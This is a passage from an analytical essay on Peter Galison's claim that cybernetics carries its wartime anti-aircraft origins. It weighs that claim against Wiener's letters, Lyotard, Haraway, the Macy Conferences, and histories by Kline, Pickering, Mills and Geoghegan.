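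Rosenblueth and Wiener thought it "irrelevant" to science whether machines are or can be like men. As objects of scientific enquiry, they wrote, "humans do not differ from machines." Galison asks his readers to take this remark historically. In 1941 and 1942, a gunner facing a bomber had good reason not to separate the pilot from the aircraft. By 1950, on Galison's account, Wiener still held this view of humans and machines but no longer tied it to the battlefield.

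The claim became bolder by 1950. In 1943 Rosenblueth and colleagues said only that the methods for studying machines and organisms were similar "at present," and that no difference in kind had appeared so far. They also wrote that the internal workings of machines and organisms differ deeply. A television receiver scans a picture one point after another, while the eye takes it in through about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods at once. The 1950 sentence omits these caveats, though it is still about how to study people and not about what they are. Galison includes that qualification in his essay but omits it in the interview.

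*The Engineering of Purpose* quotes an example from the 1950 reply that fits Galison's reading very well. Rosenblueth and Wiener describe a car following a man along a road in order to run him down, and ask what important difference it makes to the analysis of the car's behavior whether a driver or mechanical controls are steering it. The man is in the gunner's position, since he has only the car's motion to go on and would be foolish to wait for better evidence of intent. Galison argues that war made it seem obvious to treat intention as self-correction, and the example shows how natural this seems to someone under attack. It does not show that intention and self-correction are identical, because a driver would know something about his purpose that the man on the road does not.

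### Mind

Wiener applied the same reasoning to gremlins, the imaginary creatures that wartime airmen blamed for trouble with their planes. Designers shape the wings so that the plane steadies itself. A pilot who forces his own plane into an unusual maneuver feels it push back, and he may take this for a hostile personality. Wiener argued that people sense a will in one another in much the same way, by meeting a self-maintaining mechanism that helps or resists what they are doing.

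By 1944 Wiener was suggesting that electrical systems might duplicate every function of the brain. Edwin Boring, a Harvard psychologist and historian of psychology, found this "very attractive" and wrote to him on 13 November to offer a list of functions to duplicate. Boring translated each function into stimulus and response. Introspection became a reaction to a reaction, and a symbolic process became "a delayed, adequately differential reaction." He had fourteen items and meant to add others, such as generalization and abstraction. He asked Wiener to design circuits that matched each output to its input as specifically as a person does.

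Galison sees a new goal for black-box engineering here, the re-creation of the mind. But Boring's letter was only an invitation, and he left all the difficult work to Wiener. He called introspection a reaction to a reaction without specifying which reaction or how an engineer should wire the circuit. The letter also complicates the line from the enemy pilot to the mind, because Boring already had an input-output account of the mind and wanted Wiener's circuits to go with it. He spoke for "operationally-minded psychologists," who defined mental terms by what an observer could measure, and he believed that every psychological fact could in principle be expressed in terms of stimulus and response.

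Within a few weeks Wiener was planning something broader. He, von Neumann and Howard Aiken, who built computing machines at Harvard, invited a small group to discuss purpose in machines and organisms. The three named it the Teleological Society, and it first met in 1945. Wiener explained that the meeting could not be public because so much of the relevant work was part of the war effort, but he expected the new field to include matters of "engineering, physical, and even economic and social interest."

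Wiener and von Neumann differed over what the field was about. Von Neumann had sketched a program centered on computing, and Wiener thought it left out the step from calculation to control. A computer can stop once it has produced a number. Wiener wanted the number to turn a shaft, and the machine to sense how far the shaft had turned and correct it, as the body does with a limb. Von Neumann gave way. The war brought these men together and determined who could take part, but they disagreed over the same problem Hazen had faced with his pen.

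### Two devils

Wiener extended his ideas furthest when he applied them to nature. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he pictures the scientist as playing a game against disorganization, the "arch enemy," and distinguishes two kinds of devil it could be. The Manichean devil, named for a religion in which evil is a power in its own right that fights against the good, wants to win and will bluff, cheat and change its methods to do so. The Augustinian devil, named for Saint Augustine's view that evil is only an absence or incompleteness, is chance and disorder, which may be very hard to understand but never changes the rules to defeat anyone. Wiener considered nature Augustinian. In a passage that appears in *Norbert Wiener's Animal/Machine*, he describes machines and organisms alike as pockets of organization in a world that tends to run down.

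Galison sees this as the last step in an extension that began with the enemy bomber pilot, and Wiener's language supports that reading. A scientist doesn't obviously need games, enemies or devils to explain how the tides work, yet Wiener chose to describe research in those terms.

The mathematics supports the opposite view. Wiener's theory of prediction deals with stationary time series, meaning records whose statistical pattern stays the same over time. Suppose a pilot turns left after nine shell bursts out of ten. A predictor that learns this can aim left and will usually be right, as long as the pilot keeps his habit. But unlike a gust of wind, the pilot can change course because someone has predicted his behavior. If he realizes what the gunners are doing, he can turn right, and his record will have misled them. If they adjust, he can switch again. In the simplest case, where left and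 right are equally good for him, his best strategy in game theory is to choose between them at random, so that his past turns don't help the gunners.

So Wiener's predictor suits an Augustinian opponent. He had made his name partly with work on Brownian motion, the random jostling of tiny particles in a fluid, and he applied that kind of mathematics to the bomber. He treated the pilot like a natural process in his calculations from the start, and began to treat nature like an opponent only later, in his philosophy.

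Galison can partly accommodate this. In the interview he treats both devils as calculating enemies and describes the Augustinian one as unable to change the rules. But in the essay he calls cybernetics, game theory and operations research the "Manichean sciences," and the label fits game theory far better than it fits the predictor.

A real pilot falls between the two devils. He can bluff, but over the next second or two he has few options because of the limits on dodging that Wiener counted on. During the 20 seconds of a shell's flight, he has time to do something new, so he is a more Manichean opponent the further ahead Wiener had to predict.

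## Whether the wartime origin fixes what cybernetics means

Wiener still described research as a contest with a devil years after he stopped working on guns. Galison concludes that others who take up the language of cybernetics for peaceful ends also take on its associations with weapons, opposing tactics and black-box human beings. His main examples are the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard and the American theorist Donna Haraway.

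### Lyotard's contest and Haraway's cyborg

*The Postmodern Condition* describes social life as a series of moves in a contest and presents this as a step beyond cybernetics. Galison thinks Lyotard misunderstood cybernetics. He quotes Lyotard as writing that a cybernetic machine runs on information but has no way to correct its own performance. "Nothing could be further from the mark," Galison answers, because Wiener's machines did correct themselves.

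This answer may miss Lyotard's point. In the sentence, which Galison quotes with cuts and bracketed words, the obstacle to correction is "the goals programmed into" the machine. If Lyotard meant that a machine cannot correct its goals, he was right about the machines of Wiener's day, such as the thermostat, which corrects a room's temperature but cannot correct its own setting.

Galison has a stronger case about the role of struggle between opponents. Lyotard said that cybernetics had no theory of society as such a struggle, but Galison replies in Najafi and Galison that this idea was central to it in the 1950s and 1960s. He understands why the idea appeals to philosophers who follow Nietzsche, since they can treat morality as the outcome of a balance of forces rather than as eternal. But he thinks it is dangerous to assume that the only choice is between eternal truths and constant struggle,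 because people also deal with one another in other ways.

Haraway, by contrast, made the cyborg, or cybernetic organism, a symbol of people who have no fixed nature. A cyborg is a living body joined to a machine. As Galison reports her view, biology before the war included intelligence testing and racial hygiene, while postwar biology dealt with communication and feedback. She thought the newer biology was less open to racism and sexism because it treats the body as something engineered that people can always modify.

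Galison objects that Wiener, unlike Haraway, made power and control central to cybernetics, and that the idea of the cyborg came from an Air Force contractor who extended Wiener's work. He does not want to return to the older biology, but he warns that anyone who chooses the cyborg as a guide risks reducing human abilities to "tactical moves and countermoves."

Haraway deliberately chose a military figure, the cyborg, and meant to turn it against the military. In her *Cyborg Manifesto* she hopes that the cyborg's "illegitimate promise" might subvert "its teleology as star wars," a phrase that recalls the nickname of President Reagan's missile defense program. Galison can reply that good intentions do not remove old associations, and Haraway does call the cyborg "oppositional." But she borrowed the modifiable body, which does not need an enemy, while Lyotard borrowed the contest itself, so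 Galison's criticism fits him much better.

The cyborg's link to Wiener is also weaker than Galison suggests. The historian Ronald Kline argued in a 2009 article, discussed at length in Mills's *On Disability and Cybernetics* (2011), that early cyberneticists mostly compared people with machines and seldom tried to join them. They studied automata, networks of nerve cells, and biological and social systems. Kline found a few cyborgs in medical cybernetics, which he called a "minor research area." He added that Manfred Clynes, who coined the word "cyborg," did not think joining people to machines in this way would change what it is to be human.

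Kline was arguing against the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, whom he accused of reading later worries about cyborgs back into the 1940s. His evidence still weakens Galison's case against Haraway, because it suggests that her cyborg is only distantly related to Wiener's work. It has little effect on the rest of Galison's essay, because Wiener and Bigelow treated the German pilot and his aircraft as one unit only in their calculations, which is the kind of comparison Kline says was common.

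### Wiener after Hiroshima

Wiener's letters are Galison's best evidence that people associated cybernetics with war. When the predictor failed, Wiener wrote that he still wished he had produced something "to kill a few of the enemy." After the atomic bombing of Japan, he reported "an acute attack of conscience." He had seen his war work become part of something he disapproved of and could not control, and he considered giving up science because he knew no way to publish without his inventions reaching the wrong hands. In another letter he broke off a sketch of his research and explained, "I do not like the strongest hands of the present time."

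In a passage that Schultz (1999) posted to the mailing list nettime, Hayles adds that after the war Wiener publicly opposed nuclear weapons and refused to do any more work for the military.

Galison points out the paradox that Wiener extended his ideas beyond gunnery during the war because the predictor was too weak to be useful, but afterward tried to keep cybernetics away from the military because he thought it was too powerful. Galison concludes that for Wiener and many of his colleagues, the wartime origin had become part of what the new science meant.

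That is a fair conclusion about Wiener. The letters are weaker evidence about what cybernetics has to mean to others, because Wiener feared who would use his work. A chemist could have the same fear about a new explosive or a new fertilizer. Wiener also published *Cybernetics* in 1948 and later said repeatedly that cybernetics could save humanity as well as enslave or destroy it, so he probably did not think its military meaning was permanent.

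Hayles builds on Galison but presents Wiener as more divided. She cites Galison when she writes that Wiener used cybernetics "to create more effective killing machines," which overstates what the predictor achieved. She also finds a strong belief in the free and rational individual throughout his thinking. For example, he rejected lobotomy when the psychoanalyst Lawrence Kubie and many others endorsed it. On her reading, this belief was in constant tension with the view of people as feedback systems, so even Wiener's cybernetics did not have a single meaning.

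### What a borrower inherits

The obvious objection to Galison is that an idea's origin does not settle what it means later. Assuming that it does is known as the genetic fallacy, and the meanings of several ideas in cybernetics gradually changed.

The word "feedback" has drifted from its meaning in cybernetics. In a 1976 interview that Samuel Collins quotes in the History of Anthropology Review, the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson complained that the psychologist Kurt Lewin had come away from their discussions thinking feedback meant doing something with a group and telling its members afterward what had happened. They thought this was wrong and were annoyed that it had spread through international conferences. Lewin's meaning is now close to the everyday one. An employee who asks a manager for feedback is not thinking of gunnery, and may not even be describing a self-correcting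 loop.

Soviet officials also changed their minds about cybernetics. They first dismissed it as a "bourgeois science," according to a review of Kline's book *The Cybernetics Moment* in the Los Angeles Review of Books, but Galison says in the interview that they later promoted it almost to a state philosophy. In California in 1967, the poet Richard Brautigan imagined a "cybernetic meadow" where mammals and computers lived in harmony. Cybernetics still kept its military and political associations. The same review reports that the CIA organized the American Society for Cybernetics partly in response to the Soviet change of heart.

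Galison answered a version of this objection in 2003, when Najafi asked him how easily cybernetics could move away from ideas of combat. He rejected both the view that people can take any element of a movement and ignore its original setting, and the view that a movement has "infinite inertia," so that whoever takes one piece takes everything. He said that the Nazis developed life jackets in concentration camps, but that a person who puts on a life jacket does not invoke the Nazi system of annihilation. He also said that nobody can borrow the military's scheme of command, control, communication and intelligence as if it had nothing to do with a military way of organizing things.

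This position is more moderate than the essay's claim that the meaning of cybernetics is "indissolubly tied" to its history. It is also harder to apply, since Galison gives no rule for deciding whether a borrowed idea is more like a life jacket or a command system. His examples suggest one possible rule, which is to ask whether the new use still needs the old purpose. A life jacket keeps a person afloat whatever its designers wanted, but a command system exists to direct people toward an objective, often against resistance, and would lose much of its purpose without an objective.

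By this test, some later uses of cybernetics do keep the wartime picture of the enemy. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Galison worried about programs that searched police, travel and financial records for signs of terrorists. Analysts had to treat everybody as a set of data to find an enemy they could not see, so the picture of the enemy again became a picture of their own side. Galison also saw a limit to the older model, which assumed an enemy who thinks much as his opponents do, when nobody had prepared for attackers who carried box cutters and did not want to live.

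Bateson, by contrast, used feedback to restate his idea of the double bind, in which a person faces conflicting demands and cannot satisfy them all. A family caught in a double bind has no enemy whose next move someone needs to predict. Galison concedes that Bateson's purpose was peaceful. He also says that people in the humanities and social sciences had their own reasons for blurring the line between human and machine. They wanted their subjects to be more scientific, and they were tired of Jean-Paul Sartre's picture of a human being who defines himself by choosing his own projects. If so, the same vocabulary spread for reasons unrelated to shooting down aircraft. Still, Galison thinks the shared experience of war helps explain why English-speaking scholars chose cybernetics while the French turned to structuralism.

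### The Macy Conferences

Bateson, Mead and others from outside engineering worked through these ideas at the Macy Conferences, so the meetings are a good place to check how much of the wartime influence persisted. In the passages on Hypothesis, Galison traces Wiener's involvement in the Teleological Society rather than in these conferences. Najafi describes the Society's first meeting as the basis for the later conferences, but the Society was a closed wartime group, while the Macy Conferences were paid for by a private foundation and drew people with a much wider range of interests.

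Wiener and von Neumann took part, as did Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, who developed the mathematical theory of information. Mead and Bateson attended every conference, and Collins says the anthropologists were especially talkative. In *Boundary Disputes*, Hayles treats the conferences as the main forum for the first period of cybernetics, when its founders worked out how to describe humans, animals and machines in the same terms.

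The transcripts, which Claus Pias edited for republication, include exchanges on subjects far removed from air defense. When Kubie generalized about human psychology, Mead told him, "If you look at some other cultures, you don't necessarily find that same contrast," but he continued much as before.

In 1950 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider gave a paper on how far engineers can distort speech before listeners stop understanding it, with graphs of frequencies and clipped sound waves. Mead asked whether making sense of distorted speech was a kind of translation, and argued that this depended on how people group languages. Someone may think of French and German as variations on what they already know, but of Japanese or Hawaiian as entirely different. Others told stories of their own foreign travels, and the discussion moved far from Licklider's graphs.

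The participants also argued over whether the brain is digital, and soon found they disagreed on what "digital" meant. Licklider ended the argument with "We will use the words as best we can." The *Los Angeles Review of Books* places this argument at the second conference, but Licklider's remark probably dates from around 1950, since only the last five meetings have written proceedings.

These exchanges were about psychoanalysis, anthropology, telephone engineering and the nervous system, and none of those subjects required a hostile opponent. But the exchanges are only a few moments from seven years of meetings, and Collins chose the ones with Mead because he was writing about anthropology. They cannot show what drove the conferences as a whole.

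Galison could also say that the participants had no need to mention guns, because words like "feedback" already carried the military way of thinking. But if the absence of military talk cannot count against him, he needs positive evidence of military thinking, such as a psychiatrist who began to treat patients as opponents. Mead's interruptions do count against him, because she kept using her fieldwork to question claims that the others thought were true of everybody. The best evidence for Galison comes from Bateson, who attended every meeting and had no military purpose, yet came to believe that cybernetics had put "control," the side of it that Galison distrusts, above "communication."

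### Other starting points

Several historians begin the history of cybernetics somewhere other than anti-aircraft work. Of these, Pickering (2010) deals with Galison most directly, in *The Cybernetic Brain*. He cites the essay and agrees that military engineering is "certainly a good description of Wiener's trajectory." He then turns to a photograph from the early 1950s, captioned "The Four Pioneers of Cybernetics," which shows Wiener with Ross Ashby, Grey Walter and Warren McCulloch. The other three spent much or all of their careers studying the brain, often in psychiatric settings. *Cybernetics in Action*, a review of Pickering's book, describes Ashby as a clinical psychiatrist and pathologist.

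Ashby had been working toward a theory of the brain since the 1930s. In December 1948 the *Daily Herald* put his homeostat, a machine that adapted to changes around it, on the front page and called it "The Clicking Brain." Walter built two small robot "tortoises," Elmer and Elsie, to show how a simple machine could behave like a living thing. Both men wanted to know how a brain copes with new situations.

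So Galison's account of Wiener can be right without describing cybernetics as a whole. Pickering's evidence also shows that not knowing what is inside a black box does not by itself make it an enemy. His cyberneticists thought nobody could fully know the world, much as Galison's gunner cannot know what is happening in the cockpit. But Ashby and Walter responded by studying how to adapt, while the gunner tries to predict the pilot and kill him.

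A psychiatric origin is not gentle, however. Ashby and Walter worked when psychiatrists relied on electric shocks and lobotomies, which Pickering calls brutal. Pickering's publisher contrasts his book with the image of cybernetics as a "grim military or industrial science of control," but hospitals had their own kinds of control.

Mills finds another source of cybernetics in telephone research and the education of deaf people. She studies the "hearing glove," a device that turned speech into vibrations on the fingers. Wiener told Helen Keller, the deaf-blind writer, that it was his first "constructive application of cybernetics to human beings." The historian Steve Heims saw it as an attempt "to turn swords into ploughshares," which would fit Galison's picture of scientists seeking peaceful uses for a military science.

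Mills shows that the idea was much older. In 1922 the psychologist Robert Gault began speaking into a metal tube while his subjects felt the bursts of air at the other end. The telephone company AT&T then supplied him with equipment, and by the late 1920s he had a device that split speech into five frequency bands, one for each finger. Deaf students used his earlier one-channel version to compare the vibrations of their own voices with their teachers' and adjust how they spoke. They were using negative feedback more than a decade before Wiener began his anti-aircraft work.

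The team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology started work in 1948. Their glove also divided speech into five bands, but it kept only the rise and fall in each band's strength, which it passed to the fingertips as a slower vibration. Wiener estimated that listeners need only a tenth to a hundredth of the information in speech to understand it. But when Keller tried the device for about an hour in March 1950, she could make out the tone and tempo of some vibrations but not the words. The project ended the following year. According to Mills, Wiener neither invented the glove nor helped design it.

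Wiener became interested in the glove only as he was finishing his book, too late for it to shape the founding ideas of cybernetics. Mills's stronger evidence is the earlier telephone research, which gave engineers practical methods for measuring, compressing and correcting signals. She does not cite Galison but answers Heims, Kline and Hayles, especially Hayles's claim that cybernetics taught people to think of information as something without a body. Mills replies that the engineers thought constantly about bodies, and mostly about making them conform. Wiener wanted the glove to correct what he called the "grotesque and harsh intonation" of deaf speakers.

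Mills and Galison both think that a technology keeps traces of what its makers wanted, but they differ over who the important makers were. A reader who accepts Mills's history therefore has a reason to doubt that the bomber is central to explaining cybernetics, but no reason to think that the field's vocabulary is neutral.

Bernard Geoghegan's *Code* (2023) moves the starting point of cybernetics to interwar social programs. Siddiqui, in *Bernard Dionysius Geoghegan's Code*, explains that philanthropies funded by industrial fortunes promoted scientific analysis in the 1930s as a neutral way to reform society. Theorists in engineering, physics, anthropology and linguistics later used terms like "code" and "feedback loop" in pursuit of a unified theory. Another review, *Bernard Dionysius Geoghegan, Code* (2023), reports Geoghegan's conclusion that these hopes of improving welfare through neutral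 communication techniques shaped the work of both the Second World War and the Cold War.

Geoghegan's target is broader than Galison. *Why Is Cybernetics Still Alive?*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, describes that target as "the standard story" that cybernetics was born in military engineering, and *Code From Information Theory to French Theory*, in Leonardo, says he offers a way to divide up the century that does not depend on its wars. But his history does challenge the order of events in Galison's essay, where cybernetics begins with the enemy pilot and spreads outward. Babintseva writes that, on Geoghegan's account, the human sciences did as much as engineering to lay the groundwork for the information age. If so, Mead and Bateson were continuing an older project when they talked about feedback in human societies, and not just finding a civilian use for a weapon.

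The foundations' hopes explain why people with money and influence wanted a common language for the sciences, but not why Wiener's version described purpose as error correction. The work on servomechanisms and gunnery still explains that better. A civilian origin would not make the language innocent either, since Geoghegan also connects these reformers with colonial rule and eugenics.
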